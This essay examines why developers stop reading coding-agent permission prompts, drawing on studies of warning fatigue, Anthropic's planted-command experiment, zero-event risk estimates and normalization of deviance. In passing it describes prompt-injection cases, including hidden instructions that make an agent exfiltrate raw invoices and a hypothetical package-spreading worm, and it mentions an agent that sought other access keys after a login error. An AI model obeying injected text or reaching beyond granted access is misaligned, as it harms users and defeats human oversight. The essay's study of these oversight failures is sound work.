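Habituation is the fall in attention to a repeated signal. Someone who moves next to a railway eventually stops noticing the trains, without deciding to. Similarly, a developer who has approved `npm test` forty times may recognise the prompt's format and press yes before taking in the command. If the next prompt looks the same but its command would delete a folder she needs, she may approve that too.

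Approval fatigue has a slightly different cause. Each decision takes effort, and people who have made many put less into the next one. Rest should help a tired developer, but it won't help one who has learned that the approval prompt never matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most developers said agents had lightened their workload, yet many still found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

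Both processes lower c, the share of dangerous actions a developer catches, without changing her view of the danger. They should affect developers who love the agent about as much as those who can't stand it, provided both groups answer the same number of prompts.

The effects of fatigue can also outlast the session. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired. Yet when a tired developer clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, that one approval becomes a lasting rule, and she gets no later prompt that might make her reconsider.

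### When ignoring security advice makes sense

People who stop reading warnings may also be making a reasonable choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are not lazy, because the advice often costs them more than it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Even if a piece of advice prevented every attack, it would save time overall only if following it took each user less than

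**10 hours × 1% ÷ 365 ≈ 1 second a day**

His real examples were not much more favourable. He put American losses from phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords, at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. At the minimum wage of the time, avoiding that loss was worth less than three minutes of effort a year, and banks usually refunded the money. He also knew of no evidence that a certificate warning, which a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity, had ever saved a user from harm.

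Herley thought most of the security advice would be beneficial if following it took no effort. But security experts tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to the usual case, in which no harm occurs. His test for good advice is the same as the rule for permission prompts, in which the developer weighs the time the prompts take (w·t) against the loss they prevent (c·p·L).

In the earlier invented example, the developer's time costs $1 a minute and her expected loss without prompts is $20 a day. If she catches 80% of dangerous actions, the prompts are worth up to 16 minutes of her time a day. If she catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, they are worth only 2.7 minutes, or about eight seconds each for 20 prompts. This effect can compound. When she reads faster, she catches less, so the prompts are worth even less of her time, until approving every one immediately looks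 sensible.

The argument has limits for coding agents. The losses in Herley's examples were small on average and often fell on a bank, whereas an agent can destroy a company's database with one command. A developer who skims prompts for good reasons should also slow down when the agent's work could affect that database, but a habituated developer might not notice that anything had changed.

### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

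Habits can carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish careful answers from automatic ones. They concluded that people had probably learned the habit from seeing licence agreements so often.

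A developer may already have the habit of answering prompts quickly before she installs her first coding agent, because cookie notices give her plenty of practice. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), among visitors who answered within three minutes, the median time was four seconds for a notice with two options and seven or eight seconds for notices that listed several categories or companies.

But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

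| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, people heeded the warning most of the time. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while certificate warnings often came from harmless sites with faulty settings. People mostly obeyed the warnings that were reliable, as we would expect from Herley's argument.

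Repetition probably mattered too. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who avoided one such site but visited another nine times would click through 50% of warnings in Firefox (one of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). Part of the gap between the browsers could therefore appear even if their users behaved the same way, but Chrome users may also have paid less attention because they saw more warnings.

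Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error and 57.4% of warnings for expired certificates, which were rarer. They also responded faster to the common error, with a median time of about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, though people may also have known that some of the sites with the common error were safe.

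These results suggest that people can respond to warnings, but browser warnings are much rarer than permission prompts. Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four over about five weeks. Anthropic writes that permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions every day.

Technical skill may not make people much more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so they had no obvious reason to take more risks. For Chrome's malware warnings, however, Windows users clicked through more often.

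### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed.

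143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated review, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person checking after the automated review would have added very little. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the review blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the review to recognise, so human attention was weakest where a backup to the review mattered most. The six refusals are too few for a precise estimate.

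Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation and fatigue would both produce this pattern. In the invented example, the fall would cut the value of the prompts from $3.40 to $1 a day.

However, the decline accounts for few of the approvals. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Those 36 are only 4% of the 910 commands they approved. Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failure, which was there from the start. The testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or not cared because the environment was artificial.

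Even the decline may not be entirely due to worn-out attention. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, or how many testers saw it late. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would have been overrepresented among those who saw it late. After dozens of harmless commands, testers might also have come to trust the agent and perceive less risk, even if they were still paying attention.

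The setting probably made testers less careful than developers would be with their own files. Laboratory studies of browser warnings have had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe two in which 55% to 80% of participants clicked through Firefox certificate warnings, while real users clicked through similar warnings 33% of the time. In one of the studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If the artificial setting inflated approvals by the same proportion in Anthropic's experiment, the true approval rate would be between 36% and 52%, not 86%. This correction is very rough because the wording of the browser warnings had also changed, but it shows that the 13.6% could be far too low for developers whose own files are at risk.

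Other features of the experiment should have made testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and they had not spent months answering the same prompts on the same project. A developer in her third hour of real work may be less careful than they were.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. The company doesn't list the commands or report what share of harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The missing share matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. This objection weakens the comparison with auto mode more than the finding that people miss a planted command, although the choice of commands affects both.

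Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

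### Why developers reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Neither figure is a good measure of caution about danger, but the 39% is decent evidence that people read plans, because a developer usually has to read a plan to know what she wants changed.

Developers keep paying attention at the planning stage for several plausible reasons. Each plan covers a whole task, so there are fewer plans to review than commands. Plans are also written in ordinary language and concern something developers have opinions about. Rejecting a plan gets the developer a better one, while refusing a harmless command only delays her.

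The two formats also differ in how much they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, identifies plans and diffs as the most informative of the things agents present for approval. Most permission prompts in real products contain a raw one-line command, which is the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. A developer can't tell what the script will do by reading that command, and the same is true of `npm test`.

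That paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, for example through bypass mode, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). The paper attributes the use of bypass mode to decision fatigue, because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. This supports the idea that fatigue leads people to switch prompts off. But reports of damage can't show how many people use bypass mode without trouble, and some users in those 80 cases may have approved actions automatically because they liked or trusted the agent.

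Developers seem to pay attention mainly to the quality of the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most of those who reviewed code carefully still often approved some actions without looking closely. Developers can judge and improve a plan as they can code, so toolmakers could have them approve plans instead of single commands, as some agents already do. This wouldn't catch every problem. The plan for the agent that hit a login error and went looking for other access keys would probably have looked harmless, because the trouble began after the work had started.

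### Fewer prompts, or better ones

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a different design leads to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a simulated day with 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 113 participants, none of them developers, decided on each action themselves, used an automated review, or wrote their own standing rules. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, which can block actions, the automated review could only allow an action or pass it to the participant.

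| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Neither self-written rules nor automated review improved on approving every action. After adjustment, people with self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules failed mostly because people chose "ask" and then said yes. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without stopping anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

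The automated review serves as a test of approval fatigue because it removed eight harmless prompts but left all seven overreaching actions for the person to judge. If harmless prompts were wearing people out, those who saw fewer of them should have refused more of the overreaching actions, but they refused slightly fewer. Eighteen prompts in a little over two minutes may be too few to wear anyone out, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result after 50 prompts. It suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people judge the remaining ones well.

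Showing people more information worked better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look fine alone but are harmful in context. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the recipient and file name both look right.

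The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and assigned 20 people to each of four designs. The first design showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third was a log that also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

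| Design | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Harmful approvals fell by more than half from the plainest design to the fullest. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising that information around the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so this gain may not be real. Harmless approvals also fell by about six points, so some of the caution was misplaced.

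The volunteers in this experiment made only 12 decisions, so they had little chance to become habituated. Half the requests were harmful, which gave them good reason to stay alert. They still approved 55% of the harmful requests when they saw only a short description. That figure is not an estimate for ordinary prompts, since many scenarios were designed to hide the danger in earlier steps. But it shows that even attentive people can approve dangerous actions because the prompt leaves out what they need to know.

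Prompts that show the consequence also take about twice as long to answer. If these results held for the developer in the invented example, 20 plain prompts a day would cost her $5.43 in time and save $9. Twenty prompts that showed the consequence would cost $11.07 and save $15.17, leaving her slightly better off. Above about 22 prompts a day, the extra reading time would cost more than the extra protection saved. With a prompt every few minutes, she would again be in the position Herley described. Showing the consequence is therefore most useful when something such as a sandbox or an automated review has already removed most of the routine prompts. Hossain and colleagues also warn that habituation could become the main problem when harmful requests are rare, as they are in real work.

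### How much could happen without enthusiasm

Frequent, uninformative prompts could plausibly explain most of the approvals developers give without looking, even if none of them liked their agent. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command in a product they were paid to test. That figure is an upper estimate of the effect of prompts alone, because the artificial setting probably raised it and nobody asked the testers how they felt about the agent. The part that clearly grew with repetition was much smaller, about 36 of 910 approvals.

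Worn-out attention is also consistent with the surveys in which worried developers approve actions anyway. A developer who fears leaking a password can still miss the command that leaks it, because the two-hundredth prompt looks the same as the others however worried she is.

It is harder to tell how much fatigue contributes to the use of saved rules and bypass mode. Developers switch the prompts off deliberately, and tired developers have an obvious motive to do so, but usage data don't record motives. Fatigue also doesn't easily explain why developers would choose bypass mode for a new agent before seeing many of its prompts, unless they had already lost patience with another agent's. It also doesn't explain why Microsoft developers with a higher tolerance for risk were more willing to let AI act without approval.

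Enthusiasm may also increase fatigue. A developer who loves her agent will probably use it more, so she will see more prompts and stop reading them sooner. A survey would then find that enthusiasts approve more actions without checking them, even if their feelings had no effect on how they judged any single command. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare developers who differ in enthusiasm but have answered about the same number of prompts.

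## How uneventful sessions make skipping checks normal

After months of harmless approval prompts, a developer pays less attention to them, but she has also seen nothing go wrong. Unlike her pleasure in the agent's speed, that clean record is evidence about danger, and it could justify fewer checks. Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often as they gain experience. But a clean record is weak evidence about rare harms, and people tend to read too much into it. When many developers conclude that the agent is safe, skipping checks can become normal practice.

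### What 300 safe sessions rule out

Suppose every session carries the same chance of harm, p, and one session doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n sessions unharmed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention takes the highest plausible p to be the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This shortcut, the rule of three, works well when n is above about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications.

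After 300 safe sessions, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1% per session. If the risk really were 1%, the chance of at least one harm in the next 300 sessions would be

**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

A developer can therefore have a perfect record and still be almost certain to run into trouble later. That would take luck, though, because an agent that dangerous gets through 300 sessions without causing harm only one time in 20. The record does rule out frequent harm, since an agent that caused harm in one session out of 20 would have about a 2 in 10 million chance of completing 300 safe sessions.

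The upper bound is also a poor basis for a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using it to be cautious can backfire, and recommends combining the record with what was known beforehand. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several bounds makes the problem worse by inflating the total. A developer who added separate 1% bounds for deleted files, leaked secrets and broken databases would get 3%, although the same 300 sessions give a bound of 1% for all harm.

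The careful reader in the invented example initially estimated one dangerous day in 1,000. Suppose she holds that estimate as firmly as if she had watched the agent for 1,000 days and seen one dangerous action. After n safe days, her estimate should be 1 in (1,000 + n). Her prompts cost $10 a day and are worth keeping until the estimate falls below 1 in 1,600. That takes 600 safe days, or more than two years of work. Reaching 1 in 4,000, the figure in the earlier table, would take about 12 years.

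But if her first estimate was closer to a guess, worth only 100 days of experience, 60 safe days would be enough. So whether a few quiet months justify switching off the prompts depends mostly on how good her original reasons for worrying were.

### Harms that leave no trace

A session counts as safe only if the developer would have noticed any harm. She would probably notice a missing folder within the hour, but a stolen password may not cause trouble for months, and she may never connect the theft with the agent.

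The assumption that every session carries the same risk is also doubtful, especially for prompt injection, which depends on whether someone has planted instructions where the agent will read them. Three hundred sessions on a developer's own code are little help in judging the risk of the first session on a stranger's project.

Turning off permission prompts also removes some of the evidence of risk. A developer who reads a prompt and refuses a dangerous command learns that her agent attempts such things. In bypass mode, she finds out only if the command does visible damage. Her sessions may then seem even safer than before, although the agent behaves the same way.

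Automated review can reveal some of these near misses. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included an action that auto mode blocked. But some of those blocks were probably mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its own staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so mistaken blocks alone could account for the Gusto figure.

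### Learning the odds by trying

Experiments with small gambles suggest that people who learn about a risk by trying it act as if rare events were rarer than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 Technion students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes, then chose one for a single draw that paid two cents a point. In each group, 25 students faced each of the six pairs.

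The pair most like a permission prompt offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the students who pressed buttons gave rare events too little weight. Five of the six differences were statistically significant.

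Small samples explain much of this. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per pair, or roughly seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the pair above, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true probability, and all 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13.

Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are seldom recent, so even a student who had seen the loss might give it too little weight.

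Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could explain the whole pattern, because a student who never saw the loss has nothing to underweight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters little for a developer who has never had an accident, because she has none to weigh, but it matters more for one who lost a database two years ago and has had quiet sessions since.

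The comparison with coding agents is loose. The students faced 10% risks and losses of less than a dollar, while a developer may face a 1 in 1,000 risk of a loss that could get her fired. Developers also hear about other people's accidents, so they learn from description as well as experience. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine because parents read that 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure, while doctors remember patients who were fine. Security researchers and developers may disagree about coding agents for a similar reason, since researchers study reports of attacks and developers remember hundreds of good sessions.

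### From one developer to a whole profession

Asking other developers about bypass mode may mislead a newcomer, even though together they have far more experience than any one of them. Suppose 1,000 developers each run 300 sessions in bypass mode, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm in each session. About 741 of them will have had no accident, so a newcomer who asks around will mostly hear honest reports that bypass mode is fine. The group will also have had about 300 accidents in 300,000 sessions, which is enough to estimate the risk quite precisely, but only if someone counts them.

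The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a group can come to accept a known danger. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the people involved had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time they found damage, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgment. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which departing from a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

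All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record was consistent with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The damaged seals were near misses, which gave NASA better evidence than the count of safe returns. A developer has a similar near miss when the agent tries something alarming, she repairs the damage, and she remembers the session as a success.

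Software companies had similar habits before coding agents existed. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) collected anecdotes from his career about firms that had stopped noticing bad practice.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies let the output of language models trigger important actions even though the models are unreliable and attackers can manipulate them. Most of the time this works, so companies gradually drop human oversight. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Temporary shortcuts become normal, and eventually people forget why the safeguards existed. He considers the danger greatest when vendors make the insecure choice for their users by default.

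The essay gives examples rather than measurements, so it can't show that safe outcomes caused the change. Rehberger also blames competition, cost savings and hype, any of which could lower standards even without a run of safe outcomes. Vaughan's case differs somewhat because NASA had formal procedures for judging whether a shuttle was fit to fly, while a developer working alone on her own laptop may have no rule to depart from except the vendor's warning.

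Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", recognised himself in the argument. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about such attacks until one caused serious economic harm. Like Yegge, he knowingly accepts the danger. Three weeks after that post, he wrote in his review of the year that he runs agents in bypass mode all the time, although he is "deeply aware of the risks involved". He added that the practice hadn't harmed him yet, and that this was the problem.

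In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January), Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The worst version would be a worm that uses prompt injection to spread through the software packages developers share. He admitted that he predicts a headline-making attack every six months and that it hasn't happened yet.

Those failed predictions are evidence too. In Willison's summary, Rehberger argues that the longer developers get away with unsafe practices, the closer they come to a disaster. But if the risk per session is constant, a year without accidents doesn't make one more likely in the next session. The argument holds only if developers respond to that year by running more sessions, giving agents more access or checking less. Product data suggest that checking less, at least, has become common.

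### How bypass mode became respectable

At first, toolmakers chose names that marked skipping checks as reckless. Cursor (2024) introduced "Yolo Mode", short for "you only live once", on 17 December 2024 to let its agent run terminal commands by itself. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and put the word "dangerously" in the name of its flag for skipping checks. In July 2025, Cursor made automatic execution more restrictive by replacing a list of commands that could not run automatically with a list of those that could, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*.

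By autumn the joke had entered Anthropic's documentation. In a post of 30 September, Willison quoted the instructions for "Safe YOLO mode", which told users to run it in a container without internet access. On 21 October he gave a talk to a San Francisco meetup of Claude Code enthusiasts, which he published as *Living dangerously with Claude*. The audience cheered his slide on why they should always use the flag, but not the next one, on why they should never use it. His own advice was to use it in a sandbox. A cheer at a fan meetup is weak evidence, but it suggests that enthusiasts had come to celebrate bypass mode.

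In January 2026 a developer who blogs as rob137 wrote in *Today's Bite Point* that running an agent unchecked had seemed "slightly heretical" the previous spring, and that many people who did it hadn't admitted it. He said it was now becoming standard. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* reports that in February Anthropic's own engineers described running Claude Code in a loop with that flag to build a compiler, with a note telling readers to do this in a container.

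Jim Fisher, who works at the software company Granola, goes further in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, a post that apparently dates from May 2026. He writes that he is more nervous about engineers who don't use the flag than about those who do. He describes a developer who approves one reasonable-looking script after another, and thinks that anyone who relies on permission prompts probably has an unsafe setup.

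Default settings also changed, but towards automated review rather than bypass mode. When Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, it described the mode as a safer alternative to the flag and called its existing prompts "purposefully conservative". Cursor added Auto-review in early June, according to Code Pipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026). After the August change to Claude Code's default, Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

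This history comes largely from vendors and from people who write about their tools, so it shows more about what became respectable to say than about what most developers did. Even in August, most interactive Claude Code sessions didn't start in bypass mode. The new defaults only partly fit Vaughan's pattern. NASA kept accepting the same damage without fixing the joint, while Anthropic replaced one check with another and published tests of the new one. Rehberger's worry still partly applies because the new check is itself a model. In March, Willison (2026) said he still wanted agents to run in a sandbox by default because a sandbox enforces fixed limits.

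### Earned trust or drift

Developers may trust agents more because agents have improved a great deal and the risk has fallen. Willison makes this case in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (May 2026), where he says he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software other people depend on. He compares this to using another team's software without reading its code. He is uneasy because a team has a reputation to lose and an agent doesn't, but Claude Code keeps getting straightforward work right. He also sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" in his own behaviour, and can't say how much of his trust is justified.

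Other developers link their trust to particular models. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a personal account from early 2026, describes a developer who stopped writing code after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, stopped reviewing it after Opus 4.5 and set up bypass mode after Opus 4.6. This trust seems to follow capability, but only about ten weeks separated the last two models. At five sessions a day, that is about 350 sessions, enough to put the upper bound at about 0.9% for the old model. The new model starts with no record, though its user can reasonably expect it to resemble the old one.

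rob137 offers an analogy with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Shipping that output without inspecting it must once have seemed reckless, and he knows no web developer who reads it now. He concedes that AI-written code may fail in ways that make close human review permanently necessary. There is a further difference. A compiler doesn't follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a comment, while an agent might.

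Recent tests suggest that this risk is now low for some models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on several models in July 2026. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. In bypass mode without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with full access. The risk a developer accepts in bypass mode therefore depends heavily on which model she uses.

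By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.4%. But ten tries at the same scenario aren't independent, and if only the 72 scenarios count, the bound is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic did not report that model's score, so the test can't show how far the risk has fallen between generations. Willison accepted in August that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the disaster he expects.

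Researchers could distinguish earned trust from drift by watching how developers respond when the danger changes:

| Observation | If trust follows the evidence | If standards are drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per session by model generation | Falls as developers check less | Stays flat while developers check less |
| Switch to a less reliable model | Developers turn prompts back on | Settings stay as they were |
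| Near miss | Developers add a rule or a sandbox | Developers explain it away |
| Work with more at stake | Checks stay on for longer | Checks disappear there too |

The evidence on the last row is mixed. Many vibe coders say they take more care when the stakes are higher, but the developers of safety-critical systems surveyed by Wu and colleagues did not seem to. Tool design can also produce something like drift without any change in the developer's attitude. For example, a "don't ask again" rule that a developer saved for one model still applies when she switches to another.

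Harm rates by model generation would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes close, but it groups them by permission mode rather than by model. A useful study would take a random sample of all sessions and compare models in the same mode on similar work, since otherwise the effect of a better safeguard could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. It would also have to count harm per developer, since people may use a better agent much more.

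No developer could collect this evidence alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful sessions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a developer would need about 47,000 sessions with each model, which would take 26 years per model at five sessions a day. Anthropic already uses a model to grade the harm in flagged sessions, and Anthropic could grade a random sample of sessions from each model generation in the same way.

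## Whether safeguards lead developers to take more risk

Developers can make an agent less dangerous, for example by running it in a sandbox or backing up their files. But if a safeguard makes them feel secure enough to leave the agent alone for longer or give it more access, they may lose some of that protection. Risk compensation means taking more risk after adding a safeguard, which cancels part or all of its benefit. Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they are content with. A sandbox still helps if riskier behaviour cancels a third of its benefit, but if risk homeostasis holds, no sandbox will reduce accidents for long.

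### A thermostat for danger

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied 29 safety standards that the US government had issued for car features such as seat belts. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, which discusses risk compensation in HIV prevention, he treated safety as a good that drivers could trade for "driving intensity". A driver in a safer car loses less in a crash, and so risks less by driving faster to save time. Peltzman concluded that the standards had no overall effect, but *Give PrEP a chance* says this has since been proven wrong.

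Trading safety for time can be sensible. In the earlier invented example, the careful reader has a sound reason to switch the prompts off once a sandbox limits the damage to $5,000. Her expected loss from accidents rises from $4 a day before the sandbox to $5 a day, but she saves time worth $10 a day. But Peltzman's reasoning doesn't require people to use up the whole safety benefit. Evans (1991) notes in *User responses to changes in traffic systems* that a rational driver would take part of it as time and keep the rest as safety.

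Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, went further and argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) sets out his theory as a loop:

1. People have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being careful.
2. They compare it with the risk they perceive.
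3. If the two differ, they become more or less cautious.
4. Everyone's behaviour together produces the accident rate.
5. After a delay, that rate changes the risk people perceive, and they adjust again.

A thermostat works in the same way. Opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back, and only a new setting makes a lasting difference. Wilde's followers therefore favour rewards for accident-free work over better equipment. One of their examples is Sweden's switch to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to the earlier trend once people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

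The theory predicts that a developer who gets a new sandbox for her coding agent will notice fewer accidents and give the agent more freedom until the accidents return. But this depends on her noticing the change. If accidents happened on one working day in 1,000, she would see one only about every four years. She could hardly respond to her own accident rate at that pace, though she could respond to how safe the sandbox makes her feel.

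### Better brakes, seat belts and painted crossings

Evans measured compensation with a single number, f:

**actual improvement = (1 + f) × expected improvement**

The expected improvement is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour. If f is 0, the prediction is right. If f is −0.5, changes in behaviour cancel half of the benefit, and if f is −1, they cancel all of it. The safeguard makes things worse if f is below −1 and helps more than expected if f is above 0.

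The best-known evidence for full compensation comes from a study of Munich taxi drivers. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can keep steering during an emergency stop. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their protection in certain conditions.

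Taxis with and without anti-lock brakes had about the same number of accidents overall. But those with the brakes had fewer accidents of some types and more of others, and Evans reports that the extra accidents were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. He therefore interprets the result as a benefit, though a smaller one than expected. An earlier analysis had predicted that the brakes would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. An effect that small is hard to detect, because it takes about 1,000 accidents in each group to reliably distinguish a 12% fall from no change.

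A later road study by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, did not find the same behaviour. Drivers with anti-lock brakes didn't drive faster, brake harder or accelerate faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. The study did find that age groups drove differently, as expected, so its measurements could detect differences in driving.

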